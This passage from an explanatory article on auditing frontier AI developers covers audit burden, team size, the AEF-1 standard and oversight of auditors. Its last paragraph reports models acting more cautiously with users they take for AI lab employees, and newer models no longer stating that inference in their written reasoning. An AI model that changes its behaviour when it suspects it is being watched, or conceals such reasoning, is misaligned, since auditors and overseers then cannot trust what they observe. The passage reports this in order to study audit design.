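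Better rules could reduce this burden by having auditors ask for existing job logs, settings and test transcripts before asking anyone to write a new report. Authorities could also accept the same evidence for the accord, the Illinois audit and the European rules where they overlap. Some interruption is unavoidable, because Chiodo is probably right that auditors need to talk to staff more than they need a million documents. Six auditors each reading 100 documents a day would take 1,667 working days, or more than six years, to read a million.

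The size of an audit team limits how much it can check. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His company sells security services, but the comparison is fair. Six people could investigate a few important claims well if they chose the claims themselves, but they could not vouch for everything else.

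### Whether standards can keep up

A detailed audit standard could be out of date within months, and companies might then keep paying auditors to check the wrong things. A favourable report based on an outdated standard could be worse than no report, because customers and officials would trust it.

Auditing organisations have begun with rules for auditors rather than for models. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on access, independence and disclosure, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They suggest that an audit's conclusion should expire automatically when the developer makes a material change to the system, though there is no agreement yet on what counts as material.

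Some record checks should remain usable even if chips get faster and training methods change, because an auditor will still be able to compare a declared total with the job logs or a file with its hash. Tests of behaviour are more likely to need constant revision. Krywko reports that in August Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they inferred the user was, and tended to be more cautious with users they identified as AI lab employees. Older models sometimes mentioned this identification in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. A model could easily mistake an embedded evaluator working on the developer's own computers for an employee, so the access that helps an auditor read the records might make the model's behaviour harder to judge.
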